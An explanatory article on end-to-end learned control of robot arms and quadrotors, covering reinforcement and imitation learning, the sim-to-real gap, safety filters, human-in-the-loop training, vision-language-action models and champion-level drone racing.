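# End-to-end learned control of robot arms and quadrotors, and the safety layers it needs on hardware

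## What do "end to end" and "safety layer" mean in robot control?

A robot controller is a program that reads sensors and sets motors, often hundreds of times a second. Much of the research on learned controllers uses robot arms, which are chains of rigid links with a motor at each joint, and quadrotors, which are small aircraft that steer by changing the speeds of their four propellers. Engineers have long written controllers for both by hand, starting from the equations of motion. Over the past decade or so, researchers have also trained neural networks to do part of that job, or nearly all of it. "End to end" describes how much of the job the network does. A network can perform very well and still send a command that wrecks the machine, so some designs put a separate component, called a safety layer, between the network and the motors to limit what the network can make the machine do.

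### The control loop and the conventional cascade

Every controller runs much the same loop. Sensors take measurements, an estimator combines them into a best guess of where the machine is and how it is moving, the controller computes a command, and the motors carry it out. Then the sensors measure the result. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the loop as two equations:

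x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

y(k) = h(x(k), v(k))

The function f describes the physics, which determines the state x at the next time step from the present state, the command u and disturbances w such as wind gusts. The function h describes the sensors, whose readings y depend on the state and measurement noise v.

The state is everything one would need to know now to predict what the machine does next. For a quadrotor, *Learning to Fly in Seconds* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2023) uses 17 numbers: position, orientation, velocity, rotation rate and the speeds of the four rotors. An observation is what the controller receives, which is usually less than the full state. Most real quadrotors, for example, cannot measure rotor speed. Machine learning researchers call the command an action. A policy is the learned function, here a neural network, that turns observations into commands.

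Conventional controllers split the work into a cascade of stages, as *Controller Diagrams* shows for PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. A planner supplies target positions. The position controller turns the distance to the target into a desired velocity, and the velocity controller turns the error in velocity into a desired acceleration. The software converts that acceleration into a total thrust and an attitude, the orientation the drone needs to point its thrust the right way. An attitude controller then computes rotation rates, a rate controller compares them with the gyroscope readings and computes torques, and an allocation step divides the effort among the motors. A robot arm has a shorter cascade, in which a planner produces a path and a joint controller drives each motor along it. The lowest stages often run in closed manufacturer firmware, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues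 (2025) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*.

Engineers can test and tune each stage of a cascade separately, but a cascade has drawbacks at high speed. A drone that flies by camera conventionally estimates its position, builds a map, plans a path and then controls its motion. *Back to Newton's Laws* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this sequence adds delay and lets errors accumulate from one stage to the next. Avoiding these problems is the main practical reason to replace several stages with one network.

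### "End to end" as a matter of degree

Researchers use "end to end" loosely, so it is more useful to state a policy's inputs and outputs. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines end-to-end learning as a direct mapping from raw sensor observations to actuator commands, but its policies mostly output total thrust and rotation rates, which a conventional controller then turns into motor commands. Eschmann and colleagues reserve "true end-to-end" for policies that set motor speeds directly, but their network takes an estimated state as input and so still relies on a separate estimator.

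| What goes into the network | What comes out | What still runs beneath it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image and joint readings | Joint torques | Motor electronics | Levine and colleagues |
| Estimated state | Speed settings for four motors | Motor electronics | Eschmann and colleagues |
| Estimated state and a reference path | Collective thrust and body rates | Rate controller, allocation | Kaufmann and colleagues |
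| Depth image and onboard state | Acceleration, converted to attitude and collective thrust | Attitude controller, rate controller, allocation | *MAD* |

Collective thrust is the combined push of all four rotors, and body rates are the drone's rotation speeds about its own three axes. The arm in the top row is the PR2 robot from *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015). The state-based flight policy that outputs thrust and body rates comes from *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022). The policy that uses depth images, in which each pixel records a distance, comes from *MAD* (2026). Other combinations exist, such as *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which goes from depth images straight to body rates, one stage lower than *MAD*.

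The closer a policy's outputs are to the motors, the more physical parameters the simulator has to get right. Eschmann and colleagues rank the possible outputs by how far each lies from the drone's position. A policy that outputs thrust and body rates needs only the drone's mass to be right. Lower-level outputs also depend on the inertia, the rotors' placement and thrust curves, the motor lag and finally the battery level, any of which a simulator can get wrong.

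Kaufmann and colleagues measured this drawback. When the test simulator matched the training simulator exactly, policies that set each rotor's thrust flew about as accurately as policies that set collective thrust and body rates. The team then switched to a more realistic model of the air and added a 20-millisecond delay. The rotor-thrust policies' average hover error rose from 1.0 to 11.3 centimetres, while the error for policies that set collective thrust and body rates stayed at 0.6. On each of the four fastest courses, at least one of the ten rotor-thrust policies crashed. Policies that commanded only a velocity were robust to the change but tracked fast courses badly. Collective thrust and body rates, the middle level, have since become the common choice, including for Swift, the drone that beat champion human racers. This level is a strong default but not a requirement. Eschmann and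 colleagues flew a real 27-gram quadrotor with motor-speed policies by simulating the motor lag and feeding the network its own recent commands.

### How a policy learns

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. After every command the training program computes a reward, a single number that scores what just happened. The return adds up the rewards of a whole run, with later ones counting for less:

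return = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Training searches for the network weights that make the expected return as large as possible.

The reward that Kaufmann and colleagues used subtracts points for straying from a reference path and from reference commands, and subtracts 500 if the drone hits the ground. With their discount factor of 0.98 and 50 commands a second, a crash two seconds in the future lowers the return by about 66 points, or 13 percent of the full penalty. The penalty discourages crashes but does not rule them out.

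The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which trains two networks. The actor is the policy. During training it outputs a probability distribution over commands, so that it tries slightly different actions in similar situations. The critic predicts the return to expect from a given state. After a batch of simulated runs, the algorithm checks whether each action led to a higher or lower return than the critic predicted. It then makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely, improves the critic's predictions, and collects a new batch with the updated policy. "Proximal" refers to keeping each new policy close to the old one, because a large change based on one lucky batch could make the policy useless. PPO computes the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. With the setting Kaufmann and colleagues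 used, it stops rewarding further change once that ratio has moved 20 percent in the favoured direction.

Training this way takes a lot of experience. Kaufmann and colleagues ran 50 simulated drones in parallel for 50 million steps per policy, which would be more than eleven days of flight at 50 commands a second. They could also give the critic facts that no sensor on the drone supplies, such as the exact mass in the current simulation, because the critic has no role after training. The trained policy has no built-in guarantees. In their overview of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, the family that includes PPO, as "none intrinsic".

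Imitation learning trains a network to copy an expert, without using a reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers record pairs of situations and expert commands and fit a network to them, much as they would train an image classifier. The expert can be a person or a slow but accurate program such as model predictive control, which solves a planning problem before every command. A network that copies such a program runs much faster than the program itself. The well-known weakness of copying is that a small mistake takes the robot into a situation that the expert never recorded, where the network makes a larger mistake, and the errors keep growing. Levine and colleagues dealt with this by collecting new guidance close to the situations their policy reached. Zhang and colleagues add that a copy depends heavily on the quality of its expert, and that good experts for fast flight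 among obstacles are hard to build.

Another method trains the policy in a differentiable simulator, which lets the program calculate how a small change in the network's weights would alter the whole flight instead of estimating the effect from many trials. Several recent flight policies, including those of Zhang and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, were trained this way. Zhang and colleagues reached their best reward with a tenth of the samples PPO needed.

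### The sim-to-real gap

Most learned flight controllers train in simulation because half-trained policies crash. But every simulator differs from the real machine, and these differences are called the sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout and colleagues sort the differences by where they arise. In the physics, real links bend and battery voltage drops under load. In sensing, the noise in real depth cameras depends on distance and surface, but many simulators add the same simple noise everywhere. In actuation, motors respond late, and closed firmware may smooth or cap a command before it reaches them. System design contributes too, for example through lost data packets. A policy can also learn to exploit a simulator's errors, earning a high return through behaviour that works only in that simulator.

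Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the gap between a simulator and the real world from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's results in each. Only the performance gap has to be small. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator that treats the quadrotor as a single moving point among planes, boxes, spheres and cylinders, and the policy flew through a real forest at up to 20 metres per second.

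Domain randomization is the most common way to make a policy tolerate the gap between simulation and hardware. Each simulated run starts with new physical parameters drawn from a chosen range, so the policy must learn to handle the whole range. Kaufmann and colleagues varied air drag, gravity, mass and inertia, the last two by 30 percent either way, which gave their drone a mass between about 0.54 and 1.0 kilograms. The method covers only what somebody thought to vary, and *Physical AI* (2026) stresses this limit in calling for direct tests on real machines. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues' body-rate policies hovered to within 0.6 centimetres in the realistic simulator and 4.4 centimetres on the real drone. They attribute the larger errors partly to changing battery voltage and uneven mass distribution, neither of which appears in their list of randomized parameters. A policy that must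 suit many possible drones may also fly any one of them less well, and Schoellig and colleagues note that it is hard to predict how much performance is lost.

### Constraints, safe sets and safety filters

A constraint is a limit that must hold at every moment, such as a minimum distance from people or a maximum tilt. Safety in this technical sense means never breaking a constraint, which is different from succeeding at the task. A drone that only hovers at its starting point is safe but doesn't complete its task. It is easier to overlook that a drone can also complete its task unsafely. In their simulated comparisons, Zhang and colleagues count a flight as successful if the drone comes within five metres of its goal without crashing, so a flight that narrowly misses an obstacle counts the same as one that stays well clear. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that two policies with equal success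 rates can differ greatly in robustness, and that some of their failures may be critical.

A robot that is within all its limits now may be unable to stay within them later. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Suppose a drone flies at 10 metres per second down a narrow corridor towards a wall. It must stay at least 1 metre from the wall, and it can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. When the drone is 9 metres from the wall, it is still 8 metres short of the limit, but no command can prevent it from hitting the wall.

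The safe set excludes such states and contains the states from which some allowed sequence of commands keeps every constraint satisfied from then on. In the corridor, with distance d and speed v, those are the states where d − v²/10 ≥ 1. A set like this is useful because it has a property Schoellig and colleagues call control invariance, which means that from every state in the set, at least one permitted command leads to another state in the set. A machine that starts inside can therefore stay inside indefinitely, as long as something always selects such a command.

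A safety layer is any component outside the policy that limits what the policy can make the machine do. Many are crude. PX4 cuts off the commanded velocity, the thrust and the rotation rate at fixed maximum values, and motor drivers cap the current. A safety filter is a more discriminating kind of safety layer. It receives the policy's proposed command, checks it against the current state, and passes on a filtered command, which solves a small optimization problem:

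minimize ‖u − u_proposed‖², over all commands u that keep the machine in the safe set

If the proposed command is safe, the filter sends it unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the closest safe alternative. In the corridor, a fixed speed limit of 10 metres per second would let the drone fly into the wall. A filter would pass the policy's commands through unchanged until the drone was 11 metres from the wall, then allow only full braking.

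The filter's calculation does not depend on how the policy works, so the same filter can be used with a hand-written controller, a network trained with PPO or a policy that imitates a human pilot. It does need the state and a model of how the machine responds to each command, including the effect of any controllers running beneath the policy. Zhang and colleagues showed that a network can fly among obstacles without a separate estimate of its position or velocity, but adding this kind of filter to that network would require a state estimator.

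## How does a robot arm learn to act from camera images?

A robot arm that works from camera images has to find an object in the picture and then move its joints so that the hand reaches it. Engineers usually give these jobs to separate programs: a vision system estimates the object's position, and a controller moves the arm there. In 2015 Levine and colleagues tested whether a single network that learned both jobs together would do better. They used the PR2, a two-armed research robot, and one fixed camera. The network set the torques of the seven joints in one arm 20 times a second. (Strictly speaking, the PR2 accepts motor voltages, which are only roughly proportional to torque.)

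Their training method also kept the network from moving the arm before it was fully trained. Several later systems let the network control the robot while it is still learning, so they need other protections.

### Guided policy search

Levine and colleagues trained this network with guided policy search. Simple controllers first learn the task by trial and error on the robot, using information that the network will not have later. The network then learns to reproduce their behaviour from images. The usual training methods did not suit this network. It had about 92,000 adjustable parameters, and the reinforcement learning methods of the time struggled with more than about 100. With plain imitation, small errors would have grown over time.

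Each simple controller is "local", meaning it handles only one starting situation, such as one position of a bottle. It receives the full state, including the object's exact position. In most of the tasks, the robot held the object in its left hand while the right arm worked, so the left arm's joint angles gave the object's position. The team covered the left arm with cloth so that the network could not learn to infer the object's position from the arm's appearance.

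A local controller is a list of linear rules, one for each time step:

u(t) = K(t)·x(t) + k(t) + noise

Here x(t) is the state and u(t) the seven torques. The matrix K(t) determines how strongly each joint reacts to the state, k(t) adds a fixed torque for that moment, and the noise makes each trial slightly different. A trial lasted five seconds, so each controller had 100 such rules. The algorithm scored every time step with a cost, which works like a reward with the sign reversed:

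cost = 0.001·d² + log(d² + α) + 0.01·‖u‖²

Here d is the distance between certain points on the hand and their target positions, and α is a constant. The squared term matters most when the hand is far away. The logarithm changes fastest near the target, so it rewards closing the last few millimetres, which determine whether a block drops into its hole. The final term discourages large torques.

To improve a local controller, the robot runs a few trials, and the algorithm fits a simple model of how the arm and the object moved in them:

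x(t+1) ≈ A(t)·x(t) + B(t)·u(t) + c(t)

With a linear model and a quadratic approximation of the cost, a standard calculation that works backwards from the last time step gives the best values of K(t) and k(t). The model is accurate only near the trials that produced it, so the size of each controller update is limited, much as PPO keeps a new policy close to the old one.

In separate experiments, local controllers learned tasks such as stacking toy bricks and screwing caps onto bottles in 20 to 25 trials each, or three to four minutes of robot time. But they depend on accurate information about the object's position. A controller that had learned to put a ring on a peg succeeded in all five trials when the peg was 1 centimetre from its expected position, but in none of five when it was 3 centimetres off.

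The network is trained to remove that dependence. It receives the camera images recorded during the trials and learns to output the torques that the local controllers computed at the same moments. This is ordinary supervised learning, which works well with large networks.

Copying alone is not enough, because the local controllers may do things that the network cannot reproduce. They use information that may be hard to see in the image, and controllers for two neighbouring bottle positions may settle on incompatible strategies. Guided policy search therefore also adjusts the local controllers to suit the network. It adds a penalty to their cost for commands that differ from the network's, and raises the penalty wherever the difference persists:

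λ(t) ← λ(t) + 0.1·ν(t)·(network's average command − local controller's average command)

The multiplier λ(t) penalizes disagreement between the network and the local controllers at time step t, and ν(t) is a weight that the algorithm increases at the time steps where the two disagree most. The robot then runs the revised local controllers, which yields images from situations closer to those the network would reach by itself. The network trains on these images, and the cycle repeats. In theory it ends when the network and the local controllers behave identically, but Levine and colleagues stopped after two rounds for their easiest task and four for their hardest.

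### A network that tracks points in the image

Networks for image classification often throw away information about where things are, since a cat is a cat anywhere in the picture. An arm needs exactly that information. In the PR2 network, three convolutional layers, which look for the same small visual patterns all over the image, produce 32 maps of 109 by 109 cells. Each map records how strongly one learned feature appears at each place. The next step reduces every map to a single point:

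weight(i, j) = exp(a(i, j)) / sum of exp(a) over the whole map

feature point = sum of weight(i, j) × position(i, j)

The value a(i, j) is the strength of the feature at cell (i, j). A strong peak dominates the average, so weak responses to clutter have little effect. The network combines the 64 coordinates of the 32 points with the arm's joint readings and passes them through a few small layers to produce seven torques. It has seven layers in total, and about 86,000 of its 92,000 parameters are in the convolutional layers. In a test of locating the shape-sorting cube, this design had an average error of 1.3 centimetres, compared with 4.75 centimetres for a version with a conventional fully connected layer in place of the feature points.

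To save robot time, the team pretrained the vision layers. The robot moved the object through random positions while the camera recorded about 1,000 images, and the layers learned to predict the object's position from each image. This took 20 to 30 minutes. Each task then needed 156 to 288 trials, or 13 to 24 minutes of motion. Total training took three to four hours, most of it computation.

### Joint training against separate training

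The four tasks were hanging a coat hanger on a rack, fitting a block into a shape-sorting cube, hooking the claw of a toy hammer under a nail, and screwing a cap onto a bottle. Levine and colleagues compared their jointly trained network with two alternatives whose vision layers learned only to locate the object. One alternative passed the feature points to the control layers, and the other passed only the estimated position, as a conventional modular system would. Each cell in the table gives three success rates in percent, first at the training positions, then at new positions (and, for the hammer, new grasps), and then with visual distractors.

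| Task | Vision and control trained together | Separate vision, feature points passed on | Separate vision, position estimate passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 100 / 100 / 100 | 89 / 88 / 83 | 56 / 58 / 67 |
| Shape-sorting cube | 96 / 92 / 88 | 70 / 83 / 40 | 0 / 0 / not reported |
| Toy hammer | 91 / 87 / 78 | 62 / 75 / 53 | 9 / 18 / not reported |
| Bottle cap | 89 / 83 / 63 | 56 / 58 / 28 | not reported |

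Joint training did better in every comparison, often by a wide margin. The modular version's position estimate was accurate to about a centimetre, but many of the tasks allow an error of only a few millimetres, so it could do little besides the coat hanger task. The jointly trained network placed its feature points on both the gripper and the object. This probably helped, because a network that detects both in the same image can correct the distance between them without an exact position for either one.

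The samples are small, between 12 and 60 trials per cell. The alternative that passed feature points on did better at new positions than at its training positions in three of the four tasks, which is probably due to chance. The advantage of joint training is too large for that much noise to explain. However, the comparison was with other learned systems and did not include a controller that engineers had built by hand for these four tasks.

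Most of the recorded weaknesses were visual. Success on the bottle task fell from 89 to 63 percent when clutter was in view. The policies also did badly when the background changed drastically, or when other objects touched or partly hid the target object.

### Keeping the unfinished network off the robot

During training, only the local controllers ran on the PR2. The 92,000-parameter network learned from recordings, which avoided the risk of running it on a real arm while it was only partly trained. The local controllers learned by trial and error on the hardware, but they were simple linear controllers, and each update changed them by a limited amount. The first version of each one held the arm near its initial position, with exploration noise based on the manufacturer's figures for the effective mass at each joint. Levine and colleagues write that this initial controller was mainly meant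 to avoid dangerous actions in the first round.

This arrangement requires knowing the full state during training. That is easy when the robot holds the object in its other hand, but tracking loose objects would require motion-capture cameras or something similar. The protection also ends with training. The finished network sent its commands to the motors, and the paper describes no separate component to check them.

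### Reinforcement learning on the real arm

Nine years later, members of the same Berkeley group let a network move the arm from the start of its training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on real arms with a system called HIL-SERL. Its networks receive small images from cameras on the wrist or beside the robot, along with readings such as the hand's position and the forces on it. For most tasks they output a desired velocity and rotation for the hand, and a conventional controller turns these into joint torques, which the PR2 network output directly.

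An operator first steers the robot with hand controls to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained to tell them apart provides the reward, which is one point when the task is complete and nothing before that. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The policy then starts training on the robot while the operator watches, ready to take over with a 3D mouse whenever the robot gets stuck or is heading for a state it cannot recover from.

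The learning algorithm can use all of this data, whoever produced it. It trains a function Q(s, a), which predicts the return from taking action a in situation s, by reducing the error

(Q(s, a) − [r + γ·Q(s′, a′)])²

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next situation and a′ the action that the current policy would choose there. The formula needs only a record of what happened after an action, so a human correction is as usable as the robot's own attempt. PPO, by contrast, has to collect a new batch after each update. HIL-SERL draws half of each training batch from demonstrations and corrections and half from what happened during practice. The policy then shifts towards the actions with the highest predicted return.

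Luo and colleagues tested twelve tasks and subtasks, including inserting a memory card into a motherboard, fitting a timing belt over pulleys with two arms, and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The reinforcement learning policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 trials on each. Most needed between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. The team also trained imitation policies, in most tasks with the same number of practice runs and a similar number of human corrections. Their success rate averaged 49.7 percent, with 29 percent on the memory card and 2 percent on the timing belt. They took an average of 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for the reinforcement learning policies. Reinforcement learning favors faster policies because the discount factor makes an earlier reward worth more, while imitation learning doesn't reward going faster than the teacher.

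The policies needed human corrections to succeed reliably at the harder tasks. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, they never succeeded at any of the three tasks tested this way. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, they succeeded 100 percent of the time at flipping an object in a pan, 48 percent of the time at the memory card task, and never at assembling a car dashboard with two arms.

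A perfect score over 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent, and it applies to one task in one workspace. Luo and colleagues also disturbed the robot, for example by forcing its gripper open or moving the motherboard during insertion. The policies recovered, but they present these tests as examples and give no success rates. They did not vary conditions extensively or test in unstructured surroundings. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of manipulation, points out that human-in-the-loop methods such as HIL-SERL do not explicitly address visual robustness, the weakness that Levine and colleagues had already recorded. The approach has still spread. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, uses HIL-SERL as a baseline for a new variant that learns five tasks on a different make of arm, again from 20 demonstrations and corrections with a 3D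 mouse.

Because the unfinished policy moved the arm, protection had to come from outside it. For tasks that involve contact, Luo and colleagues placed an impedance controller beneath the policy. Such a controller makes the hand behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to a moving target point:

force = stiffness × (target position − actual position) + damping × (target velocity − actual velocity)

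The policy moves the target point, and the controller limits how far the target can get from the hand. This caps the force when the hand is pressing on something. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a target at most 1 centimetre ahead of the hand, the spring can push with no more than 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, however bad the policy's command is. The motherboard still worked after the robot assembled it, which suggests that the forces stayed gentle.

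This safety layer is not a safety filter, because it limits every push without checking where the motion leads. The hand could still move slowly into a place where it should not be. The operator reduced some of that risk by intervening during training, but did so less as the policy improved. The fastest tasks, whipping the Jenga block and flipping the object, had less protection because the policy commanded forces at the hand directly and the team considered human intervention difficult and undesirable.

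### Vision-language-action models

A HIL-SERL policy performs one task. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a much larger network that takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements, so one model can attempt many tasks. Developers train VLAs mainly by imitation, on large collections of demonstrations in which people steer the robot. The demonstrations cover a wide range of tasks, but imitation gives the models no direct way to learn from their own failures.

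The robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025) added reinforcement learning to such a model in *π∗0.6*, using a method called RECAP. RECAP trains a general model on existing data and then specializes it for a task using experience from the robot. The robot attempts the task, and people step in with corrections. A critic like the one in PPO gives each action an advantage, which is positive if things went better than the critic predicted. The model then learns to imitate all the data, good and bad, with the advantage as an extra input that lets it distinguish better actions from worse ones. At run time, the robot's software sets this input high to steer the model toward better actions.

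According to *Physical AI*, methods such as PPO often need too many samples and train unstably when the policy is a large VLA. RECAP avoids these problems. It collects a batch of experience, updates the model away from the robot, and then sends the new version back to collect another batch. Unlike in guided policy search, a partly trained network does move the robot, but its weights do not change while the robot is moving, and engineers can test each version before using it.

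With RECAP, the model folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso with a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains are relative, so halving a failure rate of 20 percent would still leave one failure in ten attempts. The corrections gave the robot some human supervision while it gathered data, but their main role is to supply better examples.

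### Gemini Robotics 2.5 on a production line

Google DeepMind announced its newest VLA on November 10, 2026, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), the model controlled Apollo 2 humanoid robots on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order the cars on the line needed them. A separate reasoning model tracked the workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96 percent in what the company calls a proof of concept.

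A 96 percent success rate is strong for a general-purpose model in a real factory. Whether it is good enough for production depends on what counts as one attempt. If 96 percent is the rate for single parts, and nobody corrects the errors, a tray of ten parts would be complete only about two times in three. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4 percent to be difficult. Carolina Parada, the company's head of robotics, said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different things. Her remark fits the contrast with HIL-SERL, whose policies got perfect scores but each do only one task, while DeepMind tested its model on more than 200 tasks.

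Results on those other tasks vary more. For the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists success rates of 92 percent for unscrewing a light bulb, 36 percent for screwing one in, 44 percent for tying a rubbish bag and 32 percent for using a dustpan. Google DeepMind reports that version 2.5 succeeds 30 to 100 percent more often than its predecessor, depending on the task. If that is a relative increase, a 40 percent success rate would rise to between 52 and 80 percent.

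The training appears to rely mainly on imitation. Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* reports that Gemini Robotics 2 was trained on a mixture of human teleoperation, video examples and simulation. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that the developers of version 2.5 used Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's general language models, to turn real camera scenes into thousands of simulated practice runs. They combined these runs with real demonstrations and also used touch data from 5,000 hours of manipulation.

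Google DeepMind relies partly on the models themselves to protect the robot and the people near it. IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型* describes a guidance method that steers the robot away from hazards while it acts. In the company's evaluations, this raised safe task completion by 33 percent near obstacles and by 43 percent near people. Without the underlying rates, readers cannot tell how often the robot still behaves unsafely. The company also reports that the supervising language model resists 99.5 percent of disguised dangerous requests in its tests, but refusing these requests does not prevent accidents when the robot carries out a harmless request clumsily.

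Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes another protection for an earlier generation of its robot models, which should stop work when they detect a person entering the robot's operating area. According to the page, this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, as UA.News notes, so its commands reach the robot with a delay. A limit that has to act within milliseconds needs to run on the robot itself, where engineers put the filters that researchers have since built for arms like these.

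## How does a neural network learn to fly a quadrotor, and why does it crash?

A quadrotor can move along three axes and rotate around three, but it has only four rotors, all of which push it toward the top of its frame. To fly sideways, it first has to tilt so that part of its thrust points sideways. A controller can therefore change the drone's position only indirectly, by setting rotor speeds that change its rotation, then its tilt, and then its acceleration.

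A robot arm can usually stop and hold still when something goes wrong, but a quadrotor in the air cannot, because it does not return to level on its own. If a gust leaves it tilted by 10 degrees and the controller maintains height without correcting the tilt, the drone accelerates sideways at about 1.7 metres per second squared. It is almost a metre off course after one second and 3.5 metres after two. Correcting the tilt also takes spare power. A drone already at full thrust cannot speed up the rotors on its low side, so it can only slow the others and lose lift.

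The conventional cascade handles each link in this chain separately. Since 2017 researchers have shown that a small network can handle the whole chain, and such networks now fly faster than champion human pilots. They still crash. Most of the crashes with a published cause began with a wrong estimate of where the drone was, or with another drone that the policy could not detect. Few began with a loss of balance.

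### One small network for the whole chain

*Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained to set the thrust of each rotor from the drone's state. The state consists of 18 numbers, with three each for position, velocity and rotation rate, and nine for a rotation matrix that gives the orientation. Four numbers would be enough to describe an orientation, but each orientation would then have two equally valid descriptions, and the network would have to learn the same response twice. The network computes the four thrusts using two layers of 64 units.

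The team trained the network in a simple simulator that left out air drag, and scored every time step with a cost:

cost = 0.004·‖p‖ + 0.0002·‖a‖ + 0.0003·‖ω‖ + 0.0005·‖v‖

Here *p* is the drone's position relative to its target, *a* is the network's command, *ω* is the rotation rate and *v* is the velocity. Position has by far the largest coefficient because reaching the target is the task, and the other terms discourage violent motion. Each simulated flight began with a random position, orientation and speed. The target was always the origin, so to send the real drone to a waypoint, the team subtracted the waypoint's coordinates from the drone's position before passing it to the network.

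The learning algorithm used a simulator with no randomness. It ran the current policy, then returned to points along that flight, briefly altered the commands, and let the policy continue from there. Since nothing else differed between the two flights, any difference in cost came from the altered commands. The algorithm then shifted the network towards alterations that lowered the cost. Each round used about a million time steps, or nearly three hours of simulated flight, and took less than ten seconds. The policy looked good after ten minutes of training.

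It had some help. In early training the simulated drone sometimes spun so fast that the simulator's calculations broke down, and a drone that was upside down gave the algorithm little information about which way to improve. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore added a simple hand-built attitude controller:

torque = −0.2 × (tilt away from level) − 0.06 × (rotation rate)

The first term pushes the drone back towards level and the second damps its rotation. Both are one sixth as strong around the vertical axis. The rotors received the sum of this controller's output and the network's, plus a constant thrust to balance the drone's weight. The hand-built controller was too weak to control the drone alone, and with only that controller, a drone that started at high speed would fly away. But the network still learned to add to an existing controller, which is easier than learning to fly from nothing.

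The team released the simulated drone 100 times with random orientations and velocities, and counted a failure whenever it touched the ground. The learned policy failed 4 percent of the time, while a linear model predictive controller, the conventional alternative, failed 71 percent. The drone could not recover from some starts, such as upside down at full downward speed, so 4 percent may be close to the best possible. The comparison favors the network, however, because a linear controller plans with a simplified model that is accurate near level flight, and most of these starts were far from level. The network also computed each command much faster, in 7 microseconds compared with about 1,000 for the linear controller.

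The team then put the policy on a real 665-gram quadrotor without further training. A motion-capture system, which tracks the drone with cameras around the room, supplied its position. The drone flew between the corners of a one-metre square with small errors, though larger than those of a well-tuned conventional controller. Hwangbo and colleagues attributed the larger errors to the absence of disturbances in training. They also threw the drone by hand, nearly upside down and at about 5 metres per second, and when they switched the controller on during the fall, the drone flipped over and steadied itself.

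They list four mismatches between their simulator and the real machine:

- The rotors sped up quickly but slowed down slowly, and nobody knew how the motor electronics regulated them.
- The air behaves differently close to the floor.
- The battery level and the weight distribution changed, so the rotor speed needed to hover kept changing too.
- Wireless communication added delay, and the state estimate contained errors.

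In the throwing tests, the real drone was steadier than a simulated one launched from the same state. The team thinks that air drag and gyroscopic effects, which the simulator didn't model, helped steady it. A gap between simulation and reality can therefore help a policy, although it isn't safe to count on this.

By 2023, Eschmann and colleagues' *Learning to Fly in Seconds* had cut training to seconds and partly corrected the first mismatch on the list by simulating motor lag. But both teams' policies assumed that a state estimate was already available. Racing drones have to estimate their state from a moving camera, and many of their crashes start with errors in that estimate.

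### Swift and the first wins against champions

In drone racing, pilots fly quadrotors through a series of gates while watching video from a camera on the drone. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat champions at this sport using only its own sensors and computer (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). The races took place in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*.

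Swift has two parts. The first estimates the drone's state by combining camera images with readings from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. It corrects this estimate whenever a neural network detects the corners of a gate. The second part is the policy, a small network that turns the estimate into collective thrust and body rates, the same commands that human pilots give. Training in simulation rewarded the policy for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view, since a visible gate improves the position estimate.

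A policy trained only in an ideal simulator flew badly on the real drone. The team therefore flew the drone around the track with a motion-capture system running and recorded how far the drone's estimate of its state was from its true state, and how far its true motion was from the simulator's prediction. They fitted a statistical model to each kind of error. These are called residual models because they describe what remains after the simulator's prediction. The motion errors were largely repeatable, so their model predicts one value for each situation, while the perception errors were partly random, so their model produces a range of plausible errors. The team added both models to the simulator and trained the policy further, and it learned to fly with the kinds of errors its sensors would produce on that track.

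Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. The three opponents, two international champions and a Swiss national champion, had a week to practise. Swift won 15 of 25 races: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. Part of its advantage came from responding to what it sensed in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, and from measuring accelerations that pilots on the ground cannot feel. The pilots, however, had a camera that refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

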